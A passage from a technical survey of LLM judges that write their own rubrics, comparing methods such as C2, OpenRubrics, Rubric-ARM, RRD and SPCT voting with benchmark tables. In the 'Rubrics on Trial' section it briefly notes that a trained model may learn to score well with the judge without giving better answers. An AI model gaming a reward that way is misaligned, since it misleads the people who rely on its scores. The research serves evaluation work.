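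C2 keeps only the rubric with the highest margin from the helpful set and the one with the lowest from the misleading set. In the example, these are the two that state a final answer. The margin measures how far a rubric moves the judge, and stating the answer moves it a long way because it partly supplies the verdict. The real generator, a trained Qwen3-8B, also wrote a rubric like this for the problem. It checks whether the answer gives 72 and mentions 120 as a possible wrong value. The untrained model did the same, so training didn't introduce this behavior, but choosing rubrics by margin doesn't discourage it.

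### Training the generator and a judge that can reject rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara started with 5,000 UltraFeedback examples. If the 16 rubrics sampled for an example did not include at least one of each kind, they sampled again up to five more times, and dropped the example if that failed. This left 4,903 pairs of rubrics for Tulu3-8B-SFT and 4,648 for Qwen3-8B, the two open models they tested.

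DPO trains the generator on these pairs, with the helpful rubric preferred and the misleading one rejected. The two rubrics differ, so they don't cancel in the loss as the shared plans in EvalPlanner's DPO pairs do, and the loss acts directly on what the generator writes.

The judge, which C2 calls the verifier, learns by GRPO on two kinds of task. In one, it compares the answers without a rubric. In the other, it also receives a rubric and has to label it "helpful" or "misleading" before giving its verdict. The reward for the second kind is

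$$R = 0.6\,R_p + 0.3\,R_r + 0.1\,R_f$$

where $R_p$ is 1 for the right verdict, $R_r$ is 1 for the right label on the rubric and $R_f$ is 1 for the required format. Each is −1 otherwise. With the format correct, a judge that gets both right earns 1.0. It earns 0.4 for a right verdict with the wrong label and −0.2 for the reverse, so the verdict matters more.

Labelling a rubric takes much of the same knowledge as judging the answers. A rubric that requires a final answer of 120 looks reasonable to a judge that can't solve the problem, even if 120 is wrong. The judge is therefore prompted to work out what an ideal answer would contain and compare the rubric with that.

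For a new question, the generator writes one rubric, and the judge labels it "helpful" or "misleading" and gives a verdict. If the label is "misleading", the program discards the verdict and runs the judge again without a rubric. The extra steps make C2 about 2.3 to 2.4 times slower than a judge that reasons without a rubric, though C2 still outperformed that judge when both had the same amount of computation.

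### C2's accuracy and what its parts contribute

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The reasoning judge was trained with GRPO on the same 5,000 preferences, without rubrics.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Reasoning judge | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Reasoning judge with naive self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
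| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

These are means over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so C2's leads of 3.3 and 3.8 points over the reasoning judge are unlikely to be noise. Naive rubrics lowered accuracy for the weaker model and raised it slightly for the stronger one. In preliminary tests, most self-written rubrics had little effect on the judge, good or bad. C2's largest gain for Qwen3-8B was on RM-Bench, where the judge has to look past style. Accuracy there rose from 81.3% to 87.8%.

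Kawabata and Sugawara also removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on three of the benchmarks, leaving out JudgeBench. Combined with the averages of their main results on the same three, these tests show what each component adds:

| Rubrics from | Judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reasoning judge | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Untrained generator | Reasoning judge | 58.6 | 80.5 |
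| Trained generator | Reasoning judge | 62.7 | 81.2 |
| Untrained generator | C2's judge | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Trained generator | C2's judge | 64.5 | 83.5 |

Training the generator while keeping the reasoning judge fixed added 4.1 points for Tulu3 but only 0.7 for Qwen3. This is the most direct evidence that C2 teaches a model to write more useful rubrics. Replacing the reasoning judge with C2's judge added more, 4.7 points for Tulu3 and 1.5 for Qwen3. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because C2's judge trained on about 14,000 instances and the reasoning judge on 5,000, although the reasoning judge went through its data three times. For Tulu3, the two improvements overlap, presumably because a judge that can reject poor rubrics benefits less from a generator that avoids them.

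Removing the misleading rubrics caused the largest drop in average accuracy, from 64.5% to 60.9% for Tulu3, which is below the reasoning judge with no rubric, and from 83.5% to 80.7% for Qwen3. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that learning what not to write and what not to follow is essential. But this test changes both the generator, which learns by SFT on helpful rubrics instead of by DPO, and the judge, which gets no examples of rubrics it should reject. It is therefore natural for the drop to be larger than when either one alone is weakened, and for Qwen3 it is only half a point larger than the drop from replacing the judge.

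Kawabata and Sugawara showed more clearly what the judge had learned by varying the share of poor rubrics. They used 300 difficult RM-Bench questions, each with one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one it rated poor. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the Qwen3 reasoning judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, the reasoning judge's accuracy fell from 53% to 39% and C2's from 51% to 46%. C2 was slightly behind with Tulu3 when only 10% of the rubrics were poor, which suggests that this weaker judge rejected some rubrics it should have used.

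The rubrics also improved. The two researchers checked 80 rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 model and 80 from the trained generator without knowing which model wrote each one. The share with no faults rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that relied only on vague questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. But the share that imposed requirements the user never set rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. Rosset and colleagues call such requirements phantom criteria. An invented requirement that happens to separate the two answers raises the margin as much as a real one, so C2's training rewards both equally.

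### Rubrics written by a teacher who knows the winner

An earlier approach gets its first rubrics from a stronger model. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show GPT-4.1-Mini a question and two answers, and tell it which answer was preferred. The model first lists the user's explicit requirements as "hard rules". Then it identifies what makes the preferred answer better and turns each difference into a general "principle". The prompt forbids any item that mentions specific facts, names or topics, so "correctly states that Zeus is a myth" would have to become something like "is factually accurate".

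A model then judges the same pair with the rubric, and the program drops the rubric if the verdict is wrong. As with *Auto-Rubric*, passing this check doesn't prove that the rubric captures the real reason for the preference. Two Qwen3-8B models then learn from the remaining data by SFT, one to write rubrics and the other to judge with them. This step gives some protection because the model that writes rubrics sees only the question. It can't invent a reason for a known winner, so it has to predict which qualities will matter.

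The resulting system, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% over ten sets of judging questions, most of them about following instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% when Liu and colleagues only prompted it to write a rubric and then judge. More than half of the 12.4-point gain came from two sets, both from RewardBench 2. Rubric-RM came close to the 71.3% scored by a pipeline of larger commercial models, in which GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged.

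The hard rules are useful when the better answer is less impressive. In one test question, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other trained judges chose a longer answer that broke the limit. Rubric-RM's generator listed the limit as a hard rule, and its judge rejected the longer answer before comparing style.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such rubrics are too long. Most of those they examined had at least seven items. When they randomly deleted up to three items from each rubric and retrained the judge, its accuracy on held-out data stayed within 0.42 points of 95.65%. This suggests that many of the items repeat one another, although accuracy so close to 100% leaves little room to see an effect.

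CDRRM therefore adds a step before the rubric. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, examines each answer on the dimensions that matter for the question, and has to support every observation with a quotation from the request and one from the answer. It then writes a short rubric from the differences between the two profiles. A verdict check like the one in OpenRubrics filters the results, and a Qwen3-8B student learns to write similar rubrics from 3,000 examples. With an unmodified Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was as follows:

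| Rubrics | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| From a student trained on one-step rubrics | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| From a student trained on CDRRM's rubrics | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the extra step, because they use the same judge, student model and training set-up. The first row is a weaker baseline than it appears. In C2's experiments, an untrained Qwen3-8B with no rubric scored higher, with 89.1% on RewardBench and 80.1% on RM-Bench, probably because its prompt asked for criteria, detailed reasoning and sometimes a reference answer. Against those scores, CDRRM's rubrics add about one point on RewardBench and six on RM-Bench.

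Unlike the student in OpenRubrics, CDRRM's generator reads both answers. In one example, the user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete paragraph, and the other was a long, formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the report and praised its structure. CDRRM's generator wrote a rule that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence, which would be hard to think of from the request alone. It also wrote a rule against headings and bullet points, although the user hadn't ruled them out. The first rule identifies a real fault in the losing answer, but the second penalises it for a feature that many executive summaries have.

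### Alternating between the generator and the judge

OpenRubrics trains its generator and judge separately, so neither adapts to the other. Some of the same researchers address this with Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Both models are again Qwen3-8B, and both start by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgments of the OpenRubrics kind. They then take turns at GRPO:

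1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each question. The judge practises with these rubrics and earns a reward for the right verdict, plus one for addressing every item and explaining its decision.
2. The judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for each question, the judge uses each one once, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The two steps then repeat on new data. In the second step, the answers and the judge are the same for every rubric in a group, and the judge always chooses its most probable next word, so any difference in reward comes from the rubrics. The reward is coarser than C2's margin, because a rubric that makes the judge barely more likely to choose the right answer than the wrong one earns as much as a rubric that makes the right choice nearly certain. But the generator is given only the question, so its rubric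 can't include a comparison of the two answers.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten sets where Rubric-RM had scored 70.1%. It was also faster, taking 33.5 seconds to judge 100 prompts compared with 105 seconds, partly because its rubrics are shorter.

When Xu and colleagues trained the generator before the judge, the average fell to 72.4%, which they attribute to noise. While the rubrics stay fixed, the judge's reward varies only because its verdicts do. The generator's reward also varies because some rubrics make the judge more likely to be right than others. Their proof that the generator's updates are noisier assumes that its gradients are not much smaller than the judge's early in training. The experimental support is also narrow, since nearly three quarters of the drop came from one of the ten sets. That set tests precise instructions, and accuracy on it fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Removing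 the format reward lowered the average to 72.6%, and most of that drop came from the same set.

### Splitting broad items and removing bad ones

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which improves rubrics without training any model. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes a first rubric. The judge then checks each item separately against the samples. If more than two samples satisfy an item, the item is too broad to separate good answers from better ones, so the model splits it into narrower items.

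Two filters remove poor items. The first discards any item that favours an answer from Llama-3-8B over one from the much stronger GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. The second discards items that overlap with existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from about 7 items to about 20. Shen and colleagues present the first filter as a sanity check and recommend switching it off where people may prefer the weaker model's behaviour, such as caution or brevity.

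A simplified version of their mathematics shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose a rubric has $m$ items of equal weight, each of which favours the right answer by an average of μ, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two items. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The second fraction is the effective number of independent items. If ρ is 0, it equals $m$, and every new item helps. If ρ is 0.3, 7 items count as 2.5, 20 items count as only 3.0, and the total can never exceed 3.3. Adding items therefore helps little unless they check different things.

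RRD also adjusts the weights for correlation between items. The weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the item scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For example, if three items have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the two correlated items each get about three quarters of the third one's weight. The calculation needs no preference labels.

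The table shows accuracy when the same model both writes the rubric and does the judging. GPT-4o wrote all the JudgeBench pairs, and the PPE figures are for human preferences.

| Rubrics | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, PPE (%) | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Naive, from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Naive, with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 |
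| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 |

Naive rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 13 points on JudgeBench and almost 12 on PPE. Shen and colleagues attribute this drop to generic items that distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, because in this system an answer wins only if its total score is strictly higher, and two answers that both satisfy a set of generic items get the same total. Such ties could explain why accuracy fell below 50% on a choice between two answers.

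On JudgeBench, sample answers helped more than recursive splitting. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 66.8%, and the full method added another 6.5 points. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the full method's accuracy fell to 62.3%. JudgeBench tests objective correctness, so Gemini's answers probably worked in part as reference answers, giving the judge information it lacked by way of the rubric.

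### Testing each item on answers written for the purpose

The methods described so far judge a rubric by the verdicts it produces on existing answers. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead judges a rubric by whether following it would improve an answer, which matters if the rubric will later serve as a training reward. The method needs only a question, with no preference labels.

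It starts with an empty rubric. A language model proposes either a new item or a way to split an existing one, and each candidate item has to pass two tests:

1. A model writes an answer that satisfies the candidate and the rest of the rubric, then edits it as little as possible so that it violates only the candidate. A comparator, another language model, has to prefer the original.
2. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the candidate, then edits it to comply. The comparator has to prefer the edited version.

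The second test catches items that sound sensible but aren't needed. For the question "Which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime?", a candidate item might require the answer to check the options in at least two steps. Deleting those steps from an answer that complies leaves only "(C)", which is clearly worse, so the item passes the first test. In the second test, a model answers that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Rewriting this answer as two steps doesn't improve it, so the item fails.

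Yang and colleagues prove that comparing answers in this way can replace training a model on each rubric, but only if the trained model would satisfy the rubric completely and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original. In practice, a trained model may satisfy only part of the rubric, or learn to score well with the judge without giving better answers.

They also tested whether a model can recognise a bad rubric by reading it. They took rubrics from three benchmarks, added a plausible but harmful item to each, and asked two models to pick the better version. The models compared either the rubric texts or answers written to satisfy them.

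| Comparator | What it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubric texts | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubric texts | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Answers | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In five of the six text comparisons, the model identified the better rubric less than half the time. It may have treated the extra item as a sign of thoroughness. A rubric's wording is therefore weak evidence of its quality, at least for these models, and its effects are better evidence.

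### The judge's own model or a stronger teacher

| Method | What the rubric writer reads | Source of the rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Question and both answers | The judge's own base model |
| OpenRubrics | Question | A student of GPT-4.1-Mini |
| CDRRM | Question and both answers | A student of Qwen3-235B |
| Rubric-ARM | Question | The judge's own base model, after imitating synthetic rubrics |
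| RRD | Question and eight sample answers | The judge's own model, with half the samples from a stronger one |
| Rubrics on Trial | Question and the rubric so far | A prompted model, with no teacher's rubrics to imitate |

Only C2 trains a generator without any rubrics or sample answers from a stronger model, though its preference labels still come from AI feedback. To test whether a larger model's rubrics would improve accuracy, Kawabata and Sugawara gave their reasoning judge rubrics from Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy was 78.4% with these rubrics and 78.5% with C2. C2 did better on RM-Bench but worse on RewardBench 2.

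With Tulu3, rubrics from the larger model, Qwen3-32B, brought the average to 70.4%, compared with 58.3% for C2. On JudgeBench, they raised the reasoning judge from 35.8% to 59.2%, while C2 reached 39.8%. Qwen3-32B had read both answers before it wrote the rubrics, so it could work out which was correct and write questions that favored that answer. For a weak judge on difficult problems, much of a good rubric's value may therefore come from the writer's opinion of the answers.

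## Sampling many sets of criteria and voting

A developer who has no stronger model to write the rubrics can run the same judge several times instead. At a temperature above zero, a language model picks each word partly at random, so every run can produce different criteria, a different critique and sometimes a different verdict. Voting@k combines k such judgments of the same answers into one verdict. Liu and colleagues designed SPCT for this use. They treat each principle as one perspective on the answers, and expect more principles to reflect the real considerations more accurately.

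### Adding up the scores

SPCT's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, scores each answer from 1 to 10. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in sample $j$, the final score of that answer is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

and the answer with the highest total wins.

A program shuffles the answers before each sample. If the judge gives one extra point to whichever answer comes first, that point can decide a single judgment. Over eight judgments with four in each order, both answers get four extra points and the bias cancels. Random shuffling often misses an exact split, but a split of five to three leaves a difference of only two points in the totals. Shuffling does not remove biases that don't depend on position, such as a preference for long answers.

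The totals are also finer than a single rating. One rating has 10 possible values, so two decent answers can easily tie at 8. A total over k ratings has 9k + 1 possible values, which is 28 for three samples and 289 for 32. The extra values are useful only if the samples differ. If a judge gives both answers 8 in all 32 samples, the answers still tie at 256. But if it gives 8 and 8 in most samples and 8 and 7 in a few, the totals differ slightly, and that difference would probably not show up in a single rating.

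Finer scores matter most when a judge rates answers one at a time. On ReaLMistake, which tests how well a judge finds errors in single answers, sampling eight times raised DeepSeek-GRM-27B's ROC-AUC from 72.2 to 74.4, about level with GPT-4o's 74.3. ROC-AUC depends on how well the scores rank all the answers, so frequent ties lower it.

A pairwise judge gives no scores to add, so the usual method is to take the majority of its verdicts. Majority voting and summing scores can give different results. If three judgments score answers A and B at (9, 5), (6, 7) and (6, 7), B wins the vote two to one, but A has the higher total, 21 to 19. Summing is better only if a wider gap between scores means stronger evidence. SPCT's training does not directly encourage this, because its reward is the same for wide and narrow gaps.

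### Three judgments of one programming task

Liu and colleagues illustrate voting with a request for a JavaScript function that lists the first numbers of a "Tribonacci" sequence. The request gives its own definition of the sequence, which starts with 1 and 3. After that, counting positions from 0, the number at an even position n is 1 + n/2, and the number at an odd position is the sum of the two numbers before it and the one after it. The first four numbers are therefore 1, 3, 2 and 8.

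The two answers are the same program except for the formula for odd positions, where answer 1 adds the position itself by mistake. At position 3 it gives 11 instead of 8, so answer 2 is correct. DeepSeek-GRM-27B judged the pair three times, twice with the answers reversed:

| Sample | Order shown | Scores as written | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
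| 2 | Reversed | 9, 5 | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| 3 | Reversed | 10, 7 | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Total | | | 20 | 27 | |

The program has to restore the original order before it adds the scores. Without that step, answer 1 would get the 27 points and win.

In the first sample, the critique finds a mistake in both formulas, although only one is wrong, and the scores tie. The other two critiques find the extra term. The principles are nearly the same, however. All three samples give 40% of the weight to calculating the sequence correctly, and samples 2 and 3 have the same four principles with the same weights. The good judgments differ from the poor one mainly in how accurately the judge read the code. So in this example, the benefit comes mainly from repeating the evaluation rather than from new criteria.

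### The meta reward model

Some samples are worse than others, but a plain sum counts them all equally. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model, which scores the judge's outputs so that poor ones can be dropped. The model is built on Gemma-2-27B. It takes the question, the answers and one complete judgment, including the principles and the critique, and outputs a single number $m$.

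Each training example has a label $c$, which is 1 if the judgment's scores agree with the gold label and 0 if they don't. This is the same test that SPCT uses for its own rewards. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\big[c \log \sigma(m) + (1-c)\log(1-\sigma(m))\big]$$

It pushes $m$ up for judgments with the right verdict and down for the others. Some of the training judgments are the unhinted samples from SPCT's first stage, including those that the filter rejected. DeepSeek-GRM-27B wrote the rest, so the meta reward model also learns from the mistakes of the judge that it will later filter.

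For a new question, the meta reward model scores all k judgments. The program keeps the highest-scoring half by default and adds up only their ratings.

Under this loss, the logistic function σ turns $m$ into an estimated probability that the judgment is right. In the Tribonacci example, the estimates are 79% for sample 2, 84% for sample 3, and less than one in a million for sample 1. Dropping sample 1 changes the totals from 20 and 27 to 12 and 19, but the seven-point lead stays the same because sample 1 was a tie. If sample 1 had scored the answers at 10 and 2 instead, the totals would have been 22 and 21, and the wrong answer would have won without the filter.

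The label depends only on the verdict, so a judgment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason counts as good. The meta reward model also reads the answers, so it could learn to decide which answer is better and then prefer judgments that agree with its choice, without examining the principles.

### How much voting adds

The table gives DeepSeek-GRM-27B's accuracy in percent, from April 2025. The last column is the average of the four benchmarks.

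| Judgments | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, greedy decoding | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One, temperature 0.5 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8, summed | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32, summed | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8, filtered by the meta reward model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
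| 32, filtered by the meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 samples adds 3.1 points, or 4.9 with filtering by the meta reward model. Both gains are relative to the second row, a single judgment at temperature 0.5. Voting needs some randomness, but a developer who wants only one judgment can use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9%. Plain voting over 32 samples beats that score by 1.1 points, and filtered voting beats it by 2.9.

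Random sampling alone lowers the judge's accuracy by 2.0 points, with the largest drop on RMB, from 69.0% to 64.4%. Eight votes bring it back to 69.5%, so voting on that benchmark mostly recovers the accuracy lost to sampling. Only RewardBench shows a sizeable gain over greedy decoding, 2.5 points with 32 samples.

The gains also shrink quickly. The first eight samples add 2.7 of the 3.1 points, and the next 24 add 0.4. Filtering samples with the meta reward model is a better use of computation, since eight filtered samples beat 32 unfiltered ones by a point.

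Part of the filter's contribution may come from its own assessment of the answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the top-rated judgment out of 32, average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for the top eight and 72.8% for the top 16. The single judgment scored 65.2% on both PPE's checkable answers and RMB, whereas plain voting scored 60.4% and 69.7%. The strictest filter thus moved the results towards those of the scalar Bradley–Terry model, which scored 66.7% on checkable answers and 57.9% on RMB.

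The RewardBench categories show a similar pattern. Filtering 32 samples raised accuracy by about four points each on hard chat and reasoning, where the scalar model had outscored DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Filtering slightly lowered accuracy on safety, where the scalar model was much worse. Programming doesn't fit this explanation, because the scalar model scored 68.8% on PPE's Python questions but filtered voting reached only 50.8%.

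### Whether varied criteria make voting work

If new principles bring new perspectives, a judge that writes them should gain more from voting than one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues tested several judges with eight samples each, including CLoud, which writes a critique and then outputs a scalar score. The last column compares voting with greedy decoding.

| Judge | Greedy (%) | One sample (%) | Eight samples (%) | Gain over greedy |
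|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | +0.7 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | +0.5 |
| Without principles | 67.5 | – | 68.0 | +0.5 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.1 |
| Ordinary pairwise judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | −0.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that SPCT makes a judge benefit more from extra samples, but the strength of the evidence depends on the baseline. The full judge gains 2.7 points over a single random sample, and the version without reinforcement learning gains 1.5. Over greedy decoding, the gains are 0.7 and 0.5, which are practically the same.

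The judge without principles also gains 0.5 points from voting. Writing principles improves accuracy by 2.4 points with one greedy judgment and by 2.6 with eight votes, so it contributes almost nothing to the gain from voting. This agrees with the Tribonacci example, where the principles barely changed from sample to sample.

The form of the output seems to matter more. CLoud's critiques vary, but its numerical scores hardly change with them, so averaging the scores can improve little. The ordinary pairwise judge does slightly worse with a majority vote over eight judgments than with one greedy judgment. Weighting its votes by the model's probability for each verdict raises the result from 67.6% to 68.1%, presumably because the probabilities restore some of the information that a bare verdict omits.

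### Voting compared with a larger model

Liu and colleagues also argue that more sampling can substitute for a larger model. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 88.5% by voting over 32 samples, while a judge built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4% with one greedy judgment. With the meta reward model, the smaller judge reached 89.8% with only eight samples.

The larger judge had less training, however. Because of limited resources, Liu and colleagues gave the judges above 27 billion parameters no reinforcement learning and only 50,000 filtered judgments to imitate. The smaller judge had reinforcement learning and nearly four times as many judgments. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 84.5% with greedy decoding and 85.3% with eight votes, about three points below the larger one. Reinforcement learning then added 1.5 points to its greedy score, and 32 votes added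 another 2.5. On this one benchmark, a small, well-trained judge with many votes matched a large, lightly trained one, but the comparison does not show which would score higher after equal training.

The smaller judge did not save computation either. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so if the judgments are of similar length, 32 judgments from a 27-billion-parameter model take more than 20 times as much computation as one from DeepSeek-V3. The smaller model's advantage is that it fits on less hardware.

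### More rubrics without better verdicts

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) found no steady benefit from extra rubrics. The paper introduced 1,147 difficult answer pairs with human-written rubrics. It also tested having a model write more rubrics for each question, with the judge and checking procedure kept fixed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%.

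They also tried revising the rubrics repeatedly. Over successive settings, GPT-4o-mini scored 46.7%, 46.4% and 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0%, 58.6% and 58.2%. GPT-4o-mini's decline with more rubrics amounts to about 14 pairs, which could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that neither method helped.

By contrast, adding human-written checks helped a great deal. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen checks from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rubrics is the bottleneck and that extra model-written ones mostly add noise. However, the two tests are not quite parallel. Two random checks from a human rubric leave out requirements that annotators considered essential, so adding more checks restores them, whereas a 32nd model-written rubric adds a requirement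 only if the first 31 missed it.

Zhang and colleagues also do not specify how they combined the sampled rubrics. Their judge may have worked through one long pooled list instead of voting over separate verdicts, as in SPCT. A long list can distract a judge in ways that summing scores cannot.

### When voting helps

A small model explains how the same technique can help on one benchmark and fail on another. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on a particular pair of answers with probability p each time, and the runs are independent. With three runs, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

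$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This gives 78.4% for p = 0.7 and 21.6% for p = 0.3. For each pair, voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is right.

Now suppose that a benchmark has 60% of its pairs at p = 0.7 and 40% at p = 0.3. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote:

| Judgments | Pairs with p = 0.7 (%) | Pairs with p = 0.3 (%) | Whole benchmark (%) |
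|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 21.6 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 16.3 | 56.7 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 9.9 | 58.0 |
| 31 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 59.8 |

Accuracy cannot exceed 60%, the share of pairs that the judge usually gets right. The gain is small from the start because losses on the second group offset most of the gains on the first. If the two groups were the same size, voting would not change accuracy. If the proportions were reversed, accuracy would start at 46% and fall towards 40%.

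SPCT adds scores instead of counting verdicts, but the same limit applies. If the judge gives the wrong answer a higher score on average, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to have the higher total. Greedy decoding often produces the judge's most common verdict, so it removes some of the random error before any vote, leaving less for voting to correct.

Sampling 32 sets of principles and voting did not help DeepSeek-GRM-27B work out which program was correct in PPE's Python questions. It scored 50.1% with one greedy judgment, 50.0% with eight votes and 49.9% with 32. Liu and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the principles were sound in most of them. The errors usually came from answers too complex for the judge, tasks such as counting or matching patterns, or missing expert knowledge, which the judge would probably still lack in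 another run.

RubricBench also fits the model. It includes many pairs selected so that the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Such features can mislead a judge in the same direction every time. The model predicts that voting will do slight harm when a judge is right less than half the time, as GPT-4o-mini was.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on voting with current judges. Six models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, repeatedly judged whether a long research report or the record of a coding agent's work met a single human-written criterion. Majority voting improved their accuracy, more so on the coding records, but most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Peng and colleagues explain that by then the random errors have averaged out and only the consistent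 ones remain. Because people wrote the criteria, voting corrected only mistakes in applying them, not mistakes in choosing them.

Models differ in the mistakes they make consistently. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. A panel of different models could therefore outvote some errors that one model repeats in every run, although these figures come from comparing the models' errors, not from running such a panel.

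### The cost of extra samples

Running k judgments takes k times the computation, but it need not take k times as long because the runs are independent. Liu and colleagues expect about eight parallel samples to add little delay. The meta reward model adds one pass over each judgment but generates no text, so it takes much less computation than another sample.

The same computation can also be used to improve the criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara compared the two uses on RewardBench. Their system C2, which writes a rubric and rejects it if it seems misleading, generated 2,465 tokens per question with Qwen3-8B, compared with 1,018 for the reasoning judge without rubrics. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, the figures were 1,862 and 803. They therefore gave the reasoning judge 2.5 runs with majority voting for every run of C2, which slightly favors the reasoning judge. The comparisons ranged from four runs of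 C2 against 10 of the reasoning judge to 32 against 80.

C2 led at every budget, by two to three points with Tulu3 and about two with Qwen3. With a single run each, its leads on RewardBench were 3.5 and 2.0 points, so dozens of extra votes closed little of the gap. At the largest budget, each system generated about 80,000 tokens to judge one pair of answers with Qwen3. For the small model, C2's training seems to have changed the verdicts on some pairs from usually wrong to usually right, which voting cannot do.

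One way to save compute is to take extra samples only where they are likely to change the result. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation that is distinct from *Auto-Rubric*, found that panels of copies of one model changed the results only slightly, and that the effect varied by model. It suggests using several judges only for items on which the first judge has low confidence.

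The small model mostly supports this policy. A single judgment is usually enough for a pair the judge gets right 95% of the time, and no number of votes will help with a pair it gets wrong 95% of the time. Extra samples help most with the pairs in between, but the closest calls need many of them. If the judge is right 55% of the time, three votes raise accuracy to only 57.5%, and 31 votes raise it to about 71%.

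## Whether self-written criteria make verdicts more accurate

Judges that write their own criteria usually also differ from the judges they are compared with in training data, training method and output length, so a higher score does not prove that the criteria helped. Several groups have run cleaner experiments that change only the criteria, giving the same judge none, its own, another model's or a person's.

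### Exchanging principles between judges

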